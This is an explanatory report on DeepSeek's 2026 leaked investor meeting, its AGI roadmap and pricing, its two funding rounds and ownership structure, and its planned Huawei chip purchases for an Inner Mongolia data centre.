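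## What has DeepSeek told investors about its plans?

In an online meeting on 20 May 2026, while the first round was still open, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's goal is AGI and that its chatbot and API are by-products of the work towards it. Remarks from the meeting spread online in July, and a leaked transcript is the fullest record of DeepSeek's plans. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, for National Business Daily, that the meeting lasted 3 hours 44 minutes. Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour.

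### Is the transcript genuine?

Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek did not confirm the document. But institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. Li and Wen do not name these institutions or say how many there were.

Bloomberg had not verified the posts when it reported on them in July, in an article carried by Fortune (2026). Its sources said Liang paused the second round partly out of frustration at the leak. This is some evidence that the posts were genuine, because he could have told investors if they were fake, though a forgery might also have frustrated him.

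Two days after the meeting, and before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of making money. The report was less reliable about the deal, since it forecast 70 billion yuan and an investment from Alibaba, which did not take part. The consultancy Momentum Works had also mentioned the four-hour meeting in an earlier article.

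The outlet collected 52 remarks by Liang through several channels, and they closely match the transcript. It published them late on 22 July, the night the transcript began to circulate, so the transcript may have been one of its sources.

The meeting and its main message are therefore well established, but the exact wording is not. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), which reproduces the text, warns that speech-recognition software produced it and an AI model then tidied it up, without marking who was speaking. Names and numbers may therefore be wrong. In Huxiu's copy, for example, Liang talks about cutting the price of a model called "DDCP". Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) changes this to "DCP" and explains it as decode context parallelism, but that is a way of dividing work among chips and has no price. Liang probably meant V4-Pro, a DeepSeek model that became cheaper in 2026.

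The main figures in the pricing rule are safer, because Liang repeats them several times.

### Restraint

Liang describes DeepSeek's strategy as "restraint", meaning that the company passes up profitable business because he thinks this raises its chance of building AGI. He compares the business available today to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, after a Chinese saying about people who pick up the seeds and lose the melon.

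DeepSeek does not plan to make video or 3D generators. It also has no plans for world models, which predict how a physical or virtual environment will change. Liang accepts that video generation is a good business but thinks it has nothing to do with how intelligent a model can become. After OpenAI released its video generator Sora, he said, companies of every size rushed to build their own, and the small ones later gave up.

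Liang treats some other features as useful but secondary. For instance, DeepSeek will make models that handle images as well as text because products need them. He reportedly also regards hallucination, in which a model generates false information, as a product problem that DeepSeek will work on but not prioritise. Many paying customers would probably give it a much higher priority.

Liang also does not want to build a super-app like Tencent's WeChat, which people use to chat, shop and pay. When R1 brought DeepSeek a flood of users in early 2025, the company kept the service running but did not try to make money from them. He told investors that at one point the company hardly wanted to maintain the service, but the users would not leave. In May 2026 they were still purely a cost, though he thought they might be useful one day.

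His argument for restraint is partly about competition. He thinks AI could eventually make up 10 per cent of the world economy, which is too much for one company to keep. A company that aims to take 5 per cent of world GDP will lose to one content with 1 per cent, which will lose to one content with 0.1 per cent. The undercutting stops only when a company asks for too little to survive.

This argument about price competition works best if the products are similar, and Liang expects them to be. He thinks models will eventually differ only in cost, how early they come out and how pleasant they are to use. He also regards Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as temporary. But if one company did gain a lasting technical lead, it could charge high prices without losing its customers, and DeepSeek's restraint would not help much against it.

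Restraint also means giving up profits that could pay for more computing power. Liang says a lack of computing power is DeepSeek's main disadvantage against American companies, but he plays down the lost profits, saying the supply of chips limits DeepSeek more than money does. That was plausible in May, but it becomes less so as more Huawei chips come on sale.

### From agents to robots

Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase on which each step rests on the ones below:

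1. Language models, which learn to predict text.
2. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind R1. Liang calls this the step of 2025.
3. Agents, the step of 2026.
4. Continual learning.
5. Models that can develop their own successors.
6. Embodied intelligence, or robots that can do housework and care for old people.

Liang thinks current models already outperform people if they get a clear task and all the relevant background. But nobody can write all the background down. After a new employee has spent about two months getting to know a company, a manager can say "ask Wang to come over". The manager would have to tell an AI model who Wang is, what Wang does and where to look. Liang does not expect models to replace employees until they can learn such things on the job.

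Liang puts continual learning before robots because it would also speed up research. A model that could learn like a new colleague could do much of the work of building the next model, and later models could do much of the work on robots. If DeepSeek started with robots, its staff would have to do all this themselves, which Liang says would be exhausting. He wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first and to customers second, because he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI.

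Liang expects the fifth step to be a long and gradual change. He calls it a "singularity", a word people often use for a moment when machines begin to improve themselves and progress suddenly takes off. He told an investor that there would be no critical point, but that progress would speed up because better AI makes AI research faster.

The weak point in the roadmap is the fourth step, continual learning. Liang said nobody had yet found a method that works well. DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not got any to work. He compared the search to drawing lots, since anyone can try and nobody knows who will succeed. The search needs ideas more than chips or large teams, so he did not plan to set aside many resources for it.

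*DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes the roadmap as having "dates attached". Liang gave dates for some nearer goals. He thought Chinese models might match foreign ones at what current methods can do within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026. But he added that this would not be AGI. When an investor asked when continual learning might arrive, he gave no date, so investors were paying partly for a discovery that nobody knew how to make.

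The steps of the staircase may also overlap. Liang said DeepSeek already needed AI to help it develop AI, though the models still worked alongside people. So the fifth step has partly begun before anyone has completed the fourth.

### Publishing the strongest models

Liang told investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models, probably including the strongest. He saw no benefit in keeping them closed. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Penghui Li, 2026) reports this as a plan, which is slightly firmer than Liang's "probably". DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy has since introduced a stricter review of the strongest models before release.

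Liang also said that the models DeepSeek publishes are the same ones it runs itself, and he ruled out keeping a better version for paying customers.

His reasons are partly moral and partly practical. He says openness is part of the vision that holds the staff together, whereas he thinks Zhipu publishes its models reluctantly. He would even help competitors who had trouble running DeepSeek's models, because he worries they will get some detail wrong and make the models look slow or bad.

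One objection is that a bigger company could use a free model to win DeepSeek's customers. Liang said people had raised this in 2025, when Tencent offered DeepSeek's model to its own huge audience, and he saw no loss of users as a result. That is some evidence for his view, but it comes from a free chatbot that earned DeepSeek nothing, and a rival host would do more damage by taking paying customers.

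### The ten-month pricing rule

DeepSeek's answer to rival hosts is its pricing. Liang said the company sets API prices so that newly bought equipment earns back its cost in ten months. He equates this with a sixfold profit. He did not show the sum, but the two figures fit together if the equipment stays in use for five years:

60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

A server that costs 1 million yuan has to bring in 100,000 yuan a month to pay for itself in ten months. At that rate it brings in 6 million yuan over five years, of which 1 million recovers the purchase price. The return is sixfold if it means income, but the profit is at most five times the purchase price.

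Liang would write off Nvidia's chips over five years, according to Ifeng Tech, but Huawei's over three at most, because after that they would use too much electricity for the work they do. At the same monthly income, a Huawei server would bring in only 3.6 times its cost in that time. This matters because DeepSeek reportedly wants to buy Huawei chips in large numbers.

The sum also assumes that income stays the same for five years. API prices tend to fall as models become cheaper to run, and an old server cannot always make up for this by handling more requests. The table below shows what happens if a server's income is steady for the first year and then falls by 30 per cent a year, a rate chosen only as an example.

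| Time in use | Steady income | Income falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.6 times the cost | 2.6 times the cost |
| 5 years | 6 times the cost | 3.3 times the cost |

All four figures leave out electricity, buildings, repairs and staff. They may also leave out idle time, since Liang did not say how much of the time he expects the machines to be in use. If his ten-month estimate assumes constant use, but the machines are in use only 60 per cent of the time, the equipment would take almost 17 months to pay for itself.

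The rule's largest omission is training. Liang said at a later investor meeting, in September, that more than 70 per cent of DeepSeek's computing power went into training new models, according to Zhang's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元*, which draws on The Information. If 30 per cent of the equipment pays for itself in ten months and the other 70 per cent earns nothing, all of it together takes about 33 months to pay for itself (10 ÷ 0.3). The real time would be longer, because the free chatbot also uses some of the 30 per cent. The rule therefore describes the profit on answering requests, not the company's profit.

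It seems about right as a description of that narrower profit. Beliūnas points out that DeepSeek published a theoretical profit margin of 545 per cent on inference in March 2025, which means an income of about 6.5 times the cost. The Information reported a gross margin of 82.9 per cent on API sales for the first seven months of 2026, or an income of about 5.8 times the cost. These figures agree well with Liang's, though they don't measure quite the same thing and all of them probably came from DeepSeek originally.

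They also show what Liang means by a "reasonable" profit. Zhang reports that DeepSeek's gross margin was higher than OpenAI's and Anthropic's over the same period. DeepSeek can charge low prices because its costs are low, and it still keeps most of what its customers pay. An investor at the May meeting wrote in the chat that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that there was room to lower prices.

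He did not want to cut API prices further because he thought everyone could already afford the API, so a lower price would bring hardly any extra use. For the same reason, doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's income. He presented the decision not to do so as an example of restraint.

Three months later, in August, DeepSeek raised its API prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. Liang told investors in September that no customers had left as a result. This supports what he had said about demand, though companies may need more than a month to rewrite their software and switch suppliers.

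The price increase is harder to reconcile with the ten-month rule. If the equipment cost the same and was used as much, it would now pay for itself in about two to four months. Chips may have become more expensive, earlier price cuts may have taken DeepSeek below its own target, or the company may have decided to earn more before a listing. In May Liang recalled cutting the price of the "DDCP" model to a quarter of its original price, so a 4.5-fold increase would bring it slightly above that original price. Zhang does not give a reason for the increase, but notes that DeepSeek's prices were still among the lowest for a major language model.

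### Can other companies host the models more cheaply?

Liang claimed that an outside company cannot make money by running DeepSeek's models at DeepSeek's prices. If a request costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and it charges 6, another host can profitably undercut it only by spending less than 6 yuan on the same request. Liang said that Alibaba or Tencent would probably spend several times as much as DeepSeek, because they had not done the same work to make the models efficient. But if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, he said, a host could charge twenty times the cost and take its customers.

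A host whose costs are "several times" DeepSeek's might still be able to match its price. If it spent three times as much as DeepSeek, it could charge the same price and take in twice what it spends. The argument holds only if the host's costs are close to six times DeepSeek's or the host wants a large profit of its own. Liang gave no measurements of anyone else's costs.

In October, DeepSeek also made hosting easier for others, and gave away part of its advantage, by publishing its inference software, DeepInfer. A host outside China can legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, while DeepSeek has to pay a premium for scarce ones or use Huawei's. A large cloud company might also run the models at a loss to attract customers for its other services.

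The August price increase gave hosts even more room to undercut DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's income was six times its costs before the increase, and those costs had not changed, its income was now between 14 and 27 times its costs. The top of that range is above the 20 times at which Liang thought an outsider could compete. If customers stayed anyway, they may have had reasons other than price, such as reliability or the effort of switching. That would be good for DeepSeek, but it would mean that Liang's explanation of why publishing the models is safe was at best incomplete.

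### Did the plan change after May?

Liang told investors that DeepSeek had no real organisation. Five weeks later, the company promised to double the size of every department. By the end of September it had also raised its prices, hired a finance chief and begun preparing for a stock-market listing. The finance chief was its first, according to JRJ's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026).

Zimubang's *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026), published the day after the June notice, argues that DeepSeek was changing from a small team seeking research breakthroughs into a company that needed people to keep computing clusters stable, cut inference costs and get products to users. In Zimubang's view, building one strong model with little money is a different skill from serving many developers reliably, and DeepSeek was using its new money to catch up on the second.

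A listing would be a bigger change, because public shareholders expect regular results and may not be patient with a company that turns down good business. Liang said in May that the first few dozen employees had never thought of going public and would not have joined if they had. He had also told investors that any time spent discussing products and business models over the previous three years would have been wasted.

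But Liang had announced some of these changes himself. In the same meeting, he said DeepSeek could not get certain things done without more structure, and that he was already making changes. Some departments would get a strict hierarchy, while others would stay loose. When an investor asked how he would balance research against the demands of the stock market, he said he wanted both. He thought that in the worst case, API sales could support a listed company even if the technology stopped improving.

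The coding product continues an existing plan. DeepSeek was already recruiting for the Harness team in May, and Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, had written that it wanted to build a rival to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Liu Xiaojie reported. Liang told the investors that a coding agent was the most important thing to build at this stage. It is a step in his longer plan, and it would help DeepSeek's own engineers build the next model.

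The June openings for specialists in medicine and law look more like a departure, since Liang had said that agents for medicine and finance could wait. But he had also said that data was almost half of what makes a model good, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling it. DeepSeek may have wanted the specialists to help label data rather than work on separate medical or legal products.

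Liang also said much the same in September as in May. Increasing revenue was still not a priority, and most of the computing power still went into training. If DeepSeek had turned to making money, it would probably have used more of its chips to serve paying customers, especially when they were willing to pay several times as much.

DeepSeek's goal seems to be the same, and most of the hiring serves it. The price increase is the clearest break with what Liang said in May, because he used low prices as his main example of restraint. The listing could lead to another break if shareholders push DeepSeek to spend less on training.

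### The growth path mentioned in October

No later account has explained what the "new growth path" in Dong's report involves beyond the larger team. Global Times also reported the spending plans for the second round, but these do not show where growth would come from.

Liang said at the September meeting that DeepSeek's smaller models ran smoothly on gaming graphics chips in internal tests and could handle most everyday tasks, Zhang reports. Using those chips could let DeepSeek serve many more users without taking its best chips away from training. It would also help rival hosts, who can buy the same gaming chips.

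This may be part of the growth path, but nobody has reported a link. Investors had to accept strict confidentiality terms for the September meeting, two months after the May transcript leaked, so another full record is less likely to appear.

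## Who paid for the expansion, and who controls the company?

DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in its two funding rounds, including about 20 billion from Liang. The largest outside investors were Tencent, with 20 billion over the two rounds, and the battery maker CATL, with 15 billion. According to press reports, the only outside investor with voting rights in DeepSeek is a state fund that put in about 2 billion. DeepSeek has confirmed none of these sums, but readers can check several of them against the company register and disclosures by two listed companies.

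### Pre-money and post-money valuations

A *pre-money valuation* is what a company and its new investors agree the company is worth before they invest. The *post-money valuation* includes the new money. The investors' stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation. If investors put 100 billion yuan into a company with a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, they own 100 ÷ 600, or 16.7 per cent.

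Existing owners who don't take part keep all their shares but own a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. In this example, an owner with 60 per cent would end up with 50 per cent.

### The first round: about 51 billion yuan

Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. The online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture capital firm IDG Capital each added 3 billion, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. Monolith, another venture firm, also put in 3 billion, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, put in about 1 billion. These sums come to 48 billion, so about 3 billion must have come from investors the reports don't list.

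Press reports differ on the valuation. Liu Xiaojie gives a post-money figure of about 330 billion yuan, while other reports put it at nearly 400 billion. In June, Reuters gave a range of 350 billion to 400 billion.

The best evidence comes from a luggage maker. Anhui Korrun had put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund that invested in DeepSeek, and because Korrun's own shares trade in Shenzhen, it had to disclose the details. The fund acquired an indirect stake of 0.8265 per cent, which implies a value for the whole company of:

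2.9 billion ÷ 0.8265% = 350.9 billion yuan

Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats this as the post-money valuation. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, the same money would have bought only 0.725 per cent. A second company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed that it had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21 per cent, which implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion. The press figure of 400 billion may come from treating 350 billion as the pre-money valuation and adding the 51 billion raised.

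Reuters warns that it isn't clear from the filings whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or whether all the shares carried the same rights. But two filings that companies made under disclosure rules are better evidence than unnamed sources, so the post-money valuation was most likely about 350 billion yuan. DeepSeek would then have been worth about 300 billion yuan before the round, and the employees' option pool would be worth about 15 billion yuan at the first-round price, rather than the 17.5 billion that Dongcha Beating calculated.

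Korrun's disclosure drove up its shares, which beat the market by more than 30 per cent in total in the three trading days to 17 July. The company had to publish a notice about the unusual trading, in which it reminded shareholders that it owned 0.0114 per cent of DeepSeek and might not get all its money back.

### The second round: about 105.5 billion yuan

By mid-July DeepSeek was planning to raise up to 50 billion yuan more, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. Talks paused over Liang's leaked remarks and resumed in August. The register is consistent with this timing. Liu Xiaojie notes that Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds the second-round investors' shares, dates from August.

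The pause does not seem to have deterred investors. On 24 September The Information was still reporting a target of 50 billion, according to *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) by the technology site Zhidx. By 30 October the figure was 105.5 billion, at a reported post-money valuation of 615.5 billion.

The strongest evidence for the funding round is a change in the company register on 17 November. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4475 million yuan to 19.9187 million, and Hangzhou Chengyan became a shareholder with a 17.265 per cent stake. Registered capital is a nominal sum, usually far smaller than what investors pay, but it shows how they divide ownership.

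The press figures imply almost the same stake:

105.5 billion ÷ 615.5 billion = 17.1%

If DeepSeek had raised only the original 50 billion at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, investors would have received about 9 per cent of the company. The register therefore strongly supports reports that the round doubled in size.

The register also allows a more exact check. Tencent's share of the partnership is 9.5653 per cent. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, as the press reports, then:

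10 billion ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan paid in through the partnership

104.5 billion ÷ 17.265% = 605.5 billion yuan for the whole company

About 32,000 yuan of the new capital went to an investor outside the partnership, almost certainly the national AI fund. At the price Tencent paid, that capital would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan. Zhidx, summarising The Information's October report, says the fund again invested 1 billion yuan, but the fund is not among the partners in Hangzhou Chengyan. Adding 0.98 billion to the partnership's 104.5 billion gives about 105.5 billion yuan, the total reported in the press.

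Only the valuation doesn't match. The calculation gives 500 billion before the round, which matches what Reuters reported in July, and 605.5 billion after it. The widely repeated 615.5 billion is therefore probably 10 billion too high. The difference may be a mistake, or the higher figure may include shares that DeepSeek had not yet registered, such as employees' options.

Tencent's 10 billion is a press figure, so the calculation is not independent of the press. But Zhidx also gives 7.5 billion for Monolith and 3.5 billion for the private equity firm Boyu Capital, and calculating from either figure gives the same total of 104.5 billion. The Information published these sums almost three weeks before the register changed, so its sources must have known the deal in detail.

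On these figures, DeepSeek's share price rose about 42 per cent between the two rounds, as the company's valuation went from 351 billion yuan to 500 billion. Tencent's first investment of 10 billion yuan would now be worth about 14.2 billion on paper.

### What the register leaves out

The register filing doesn't disclose the size of the round, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* points out. The partners' registered contributions, including 329 million yuan for Tencent, total only 3.44 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of what they reportedly paid.

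The register also does not prove that all the money has arrived, because it lists subscribed capital, which is capital that investors have committed to provide. Red Star Capital's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) reports that the deal has closed. The register omits any private agreements about votes, information or the sale of shares, so press reports are the only evidence for these.

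### Who are the 31 partners?

The register lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan. They represent slightly fewer investors, because CATL used three funds and the investment bank CICC appears to be behind two entries. Yang Xiaoxiao gives each partner's percentage. The sums below are estimates made by multiplying those percentages by 104.5 billion yuan, and they match the press figures wherever both exist.

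| Kind of investor | Estimated sums, billion yuan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital and private equity | Monolith 7.5; Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Shixiang and IDG about 3.5 each; Gaorong and Legend Capital 3 each; Hengdian and Hongzhuo 1.5 each | 34.0 |
| Manufacturers | CATL 10; the phone maker vivo 3; the appliance maker Midea 3; the electronics supplier Luxshare 2.9; the carmaker Geely 1 | 19.9 |
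| Internet companies | Tencent 10; Meituan 3; NetEase 2.5; Ctrip 1.5; Xiaohongshu 1 | 18.0 |
| State-linked finance | CITIC Securities 8; a fund linked to China Life 5; CICC 2 | 15.0 |
| State telecoms companies | China Mobile 8; China Telecom 3 | 11.0 |
| Chip industry | Shixi Capital 3.5; a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.7; the memory-chip designer GigaDevice 1.5 | 6.7 |

Companies that make things or run services supplied more than half of the money. Many of them hope to work with DeepSeek. A person familiar with the deal told Yang that some of the internet companies will do business with it, and DeepSeek wanted investors from industries useful to it. NetEase, which invested in the first round, invested again, but JD.com is not on the list of investors.

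Yang reports that certain industrial companies had to invest indirectly, through a venture firm's fund that then joined the partnership. Monolith's fund alone has 13 listed companies as backers, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and Zijin Mining. Zhidx also names the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors. Neither is a direct partner, so they may have invested through one of the funds.

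DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. Yang reports that one investor that several venture firms wanted to bring in failed DeepSeek's screening, and that others who asked for better terms were told the terms were not negotiable. Firms from the first round had priority in the second, which helped Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang. But some potential investors decided to wait after adding taxes and fees to the price.

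### How the money gets in without the votes

Both rounds used a limited partnership. In this kind of firm, the limited partners supply money and share in the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions. What happened to Tencent's second-round investment shows how this keeps Liang in charge:

1. A Tencent subsidiary, Shanghai Hengxiu, agreed to put 10 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengyan and became a limited partner.
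2. Hangzhou Chengyan put the investors' money into DeepSeek and received 17.265 per cent of the company. The partnership is the shareholder, so Tencent owns its part of the stake indirectly.
3. The general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, runs the partnership and so decides how it votes.
4. Liang owns 99 per cent of Hangzhou Chengce.

The first-round partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, has the same general partner. According to Liu Xiaojie, Liang no longer appears among the direct partners of Hangzhou Chengyan but still controls it through Chengce. Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33 per cent to 0.0001 per cent when the investors joined. Chengce seems to have contributed only 5,000 yuan, but a general partner's power doesn't depend on how much it contributes.

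Tencent's second investment amounts to about 1.65 per cent of DeepSeek (9.5653% × 17.265%). With what remains of its first-round stake, Tencent should own about 4 per cent. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary on the first round, says that investors other than the state fund got neither votes nor a board seat. In an ordinary start-up, an investor with 20 billion yuan at stake would expect votes and probably a board seat.

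EMSNow reports that the first-round investors received confidential financial information and priority in later rounds. Guo says the second round separated investment from voting rights in the same way, but does not mention information rights. Yang found that second-round investors could get little material about DeepSeek, but this seems to refer to the period before they invested, so they may know more now.

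Because of the partnership, Liang would have kept nearly all the votes even without the 20 billion yuan he put into the first round. That money was only about 39 per cent of the round, though it did limit how far his stake shrank. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, nevertheless describes it as a controlling share of the round, and Ben Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also links Liang's hold on the company to his decision to lead the round.

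A possible weakness in the arrangement is that a partnership agreement can let limited partners remove the general partner in certain cases, such as fraud. Neither agreement is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek's investors have this right.

### Does a listing end the five-year lock-up?

First-round investors also agreed not to sell their shares for five years, which would be until about June 2031. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which carried Reuters' summary in June, mentions no exception for a stock-market listing, but Zhidx's October article says the lock-up applies unless the company lists early.

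Both versions come from The Information. The June reports summarise an article that cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and Zhidx's article summarises a later one. A short summary could easily leave out an exception, but The Information seems to have had little reason to invent one, so an early listing probably does end the lock-up.

This makes the terms much less harsh than they first appear. If DeepSeek lists in 2027, as the press expects, the first-round investors would be free of this promise after a year or two. They still couldn't necessarily sell at once, because the regulator has its own lock-up rule for new shareholders. Huxiu's warning that investors and employees may all leave after five years applies only if DeepSeek is still private then.

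The sources describe the five-year lock-up only for the first round. DeepSeek may have imposed it on the second round too, since it reused the rest of the structure.

### How much of DeepSeek does Liang own?

Huxiu reported in July that Liang holds 84.29 per cent of the economic interest in DeepSeek and 100 per cent of the votes. It isn't clear whether the 84.29 per cent dates from before or after the first funding round, so there are two ways to estimate his current stake.

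If he had 84.29 per cent after the first round, only the second round has diluted it since. His stake would have shrunk in proportion to the rise in registered capital:

84.29% × (16.4475 ÷ 19.9187) = 69.6%

If he held 84.29 per cent before the first round, that round would have diluted his stake to about 72 per cent, but his own 20 billion yuan investment would have added about 5.7 points, bringing it to about 77.7 per cent. The second round would then have reduced it to about 64 per cent.

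A reasonable estimate is therefore 64 to 70 per cent. The lower end is more likely, because the claim that Liang had every vote best fits the period before the state fund became a shareholder. If employees' options are not yet in the register, they could lower the figure by about three more points. This assumes that Liang neither bought nor sold other shares.

Outside investors own roughly a quarter of the company, about 17.4 per cent from the second round and 7.3 per cent from the first. Even if they all had ordinary voting rights, Liang would still have a majority. The partnerships mainly protect his control in case further rounds or a listing reduce his stake below half.

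### The state's growing share

State-linked investors supplied about 2 per cent of the money in the first round and 27 per cent in the second, according to Zhidx's account of The Information's figures. The first-round figure is the national AI fund's 1 billion out of a total of 51 billion, which includes 20 billion from Liang. The state supplied about 3 per cent of the money from outside investors in that round.

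The Information seems to have counted SMIC, which is only partly state-owned, as a state investor when it arrived at 27 per cent. Based on the register, the two telecoms companies, CITIC Securities, the China Life fund, CICC and the national AI fund together provided about 27 billion yuan, or 25.6 per cent of the round. Adding the fund linked to SMIC brings the total to 28.7 billion, or 27.2 per cent.

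The national AI fund has better terms than anyone else. In the first round it bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept its votes and did not have to accept the lock-up. The register suggests that it invested directly in the second round too. It should now own about 0.4 per cent of DeepSeek if it paid the same price as the others. If each share carries one vote, the fund cannot block anything by itself. It could have special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, but no report mentions any.

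A Huxiu commentator thinks the exception shows that the government prioritizes control over computing power, and sees the fund's votes as a channel for computing matters. The news reports don't say that the votes are limited to any subject.

The rise to 27 per cent may mean that the state is gaining influence over DeepSeek. State-linked investors went from minor to major funders in less than five months, and DeepSeek may want to raise more money from them. Several can also affect the company in other ways, since China Mobile and China Telecom can bring it business customers through their cloud services and CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing its listing.

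DeepSeek may instead have found a way to take state money without giving up votes. Apart from the AI fund, the state-linked investors joined the same partnership as everyone else. Yang reports that one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. So DeepSeek evidently did not relax the arrangement for state investors in general, even when that meant losing one.

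The evidence on formal control better supports the second reading. State-linked investors own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, and Liang's side votes more than nine-tenths of that stake. These investors also had the same commercial reasons to join as a private fund, since Chinese AI companies of this size are rare and the first round's investors had already made a large gain on paper.

Informal influence is harder to judge. The Chinese government already regulates DeepSeek's services and will decide whether it can list in Shanghai, so it could put pressure on Liang without owning any shares. The new investors may give officials another way to tell the company what they want, but no source describes DeepSeek changing a decision because of these investors.

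## How much computing power can the money buy?

The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants would cost about 40 billion yuan, well under half of what the second round raised. But when Liang spoke to investors in May, Huawei had set aside only about 16,000 for DeepSeek. Nvidia's chips are more powerful, but US export controls make them scarce and very expensive in China. DeepSeek's computing power therefore depends mainly on what it can find to buy.

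### The gap in May

In May DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-equivalents of computing power, each equal to one Nvidia H-series chip. In the leaked transcript Liang expects large deliveries over the following months, nearly all Nvidia machines, so the total was probably much higher by the autumn. It was still tiny by world standards. DeepSeek's stock in May was less than 0.1 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that the research institute Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will ship in 2026.

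Liang described the gap with American laboratories using "active" parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, which largely determine how much computing it needs. He estimated that the biggest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, while the biggest Chinese ones had tens of billions. American companies rarely publish such figures.

He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model that large, and more for the experiments beforehand. He blamed the same shortage for nearly every other difference between the two countries' laboratories. For example, researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments, so they get less practice.

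He summed up DeepSeek's record as repeating what the Americans had done, one or two years later and with a twentieth of their computing power. His estimate of the delay ranged from six months to two years within a few sentences, so this was a rough impression.

The shortage also affected customers. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that it would have trouble handling enough requests until the second half of the year, when Huawei's new chips were due, according to the South China Morning Post.

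### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

In early September, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (summarised in TechNode, 2026). The chips would fill only part of the planned gigawatt-scale site, and the schedule would depend on how many Huawei could make.

The site is in Ulanqab, where DeepSeek was already advertising data-centre jobs in April. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reports that the city has plenty of electricity and a climate that suits data centres. The data centre could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

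A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centres by power because electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run, whichever company made them.

Epoch AI's estimates for other sites give a rough idea of how much of the gigawatt 160,000 chips would need. A data centre that already operates in the same city, possibly for ByteDance, has 221 megawatts for its computing equipment and the power of about 123,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). That comes to 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For a Huawei campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's figures work out at 2.5 kilowatts. Epoch puts a 950DT at about half an H100, so:

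160,000 × 0.5 = 80,000 H100-equivalents

80,000 × 1.8 to 2.5 kilowatts = about 145 to 200 megawatts

The reported order would therefore use only 15 to 20 per cent of a gigawatt. It would give DeepSeek about four times the computing power it had in May, but less than the existing data centre in the same city has now. Epoch expects that data centre's computing power to more than triple by autumn 2027, before DeepSeek's site is likely to open.

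DeepSeek probably cannot afford to fill the whole gigawatt yet. Epoch's cost estimates for both of the other sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, including the chips. At that rate a full gigawatt would cost $38 billion, or about 250 billion yuan, and DeepSeek raised 156.5 billion yuan in its two rounds. Epoch seems to apply one standard cost to every site, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the gigawatt is best understood as the site's eventual size, and DeepSeek would need to raise more money or earn a lot of revenue to reach it.

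By Liang's estimates, an Ascend 950DT installed at Ulanqab in early 2028 would already be past its best. He gave Huawei's chips a life of three years at most and thought the Ascend 950 would be no more than acceptable by 2027. DeepSeek may plan to use the chips elsewhere first, or it may end up filling much of the site with later chips.

### What 160,000 chips cost, and what they are worth

Dongcha Beating reports that by September Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, so 160,000 of them would cost at least 40 billion yuan. The price had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. At the old price, the same order would have cost 27 to 33 billion yuan.

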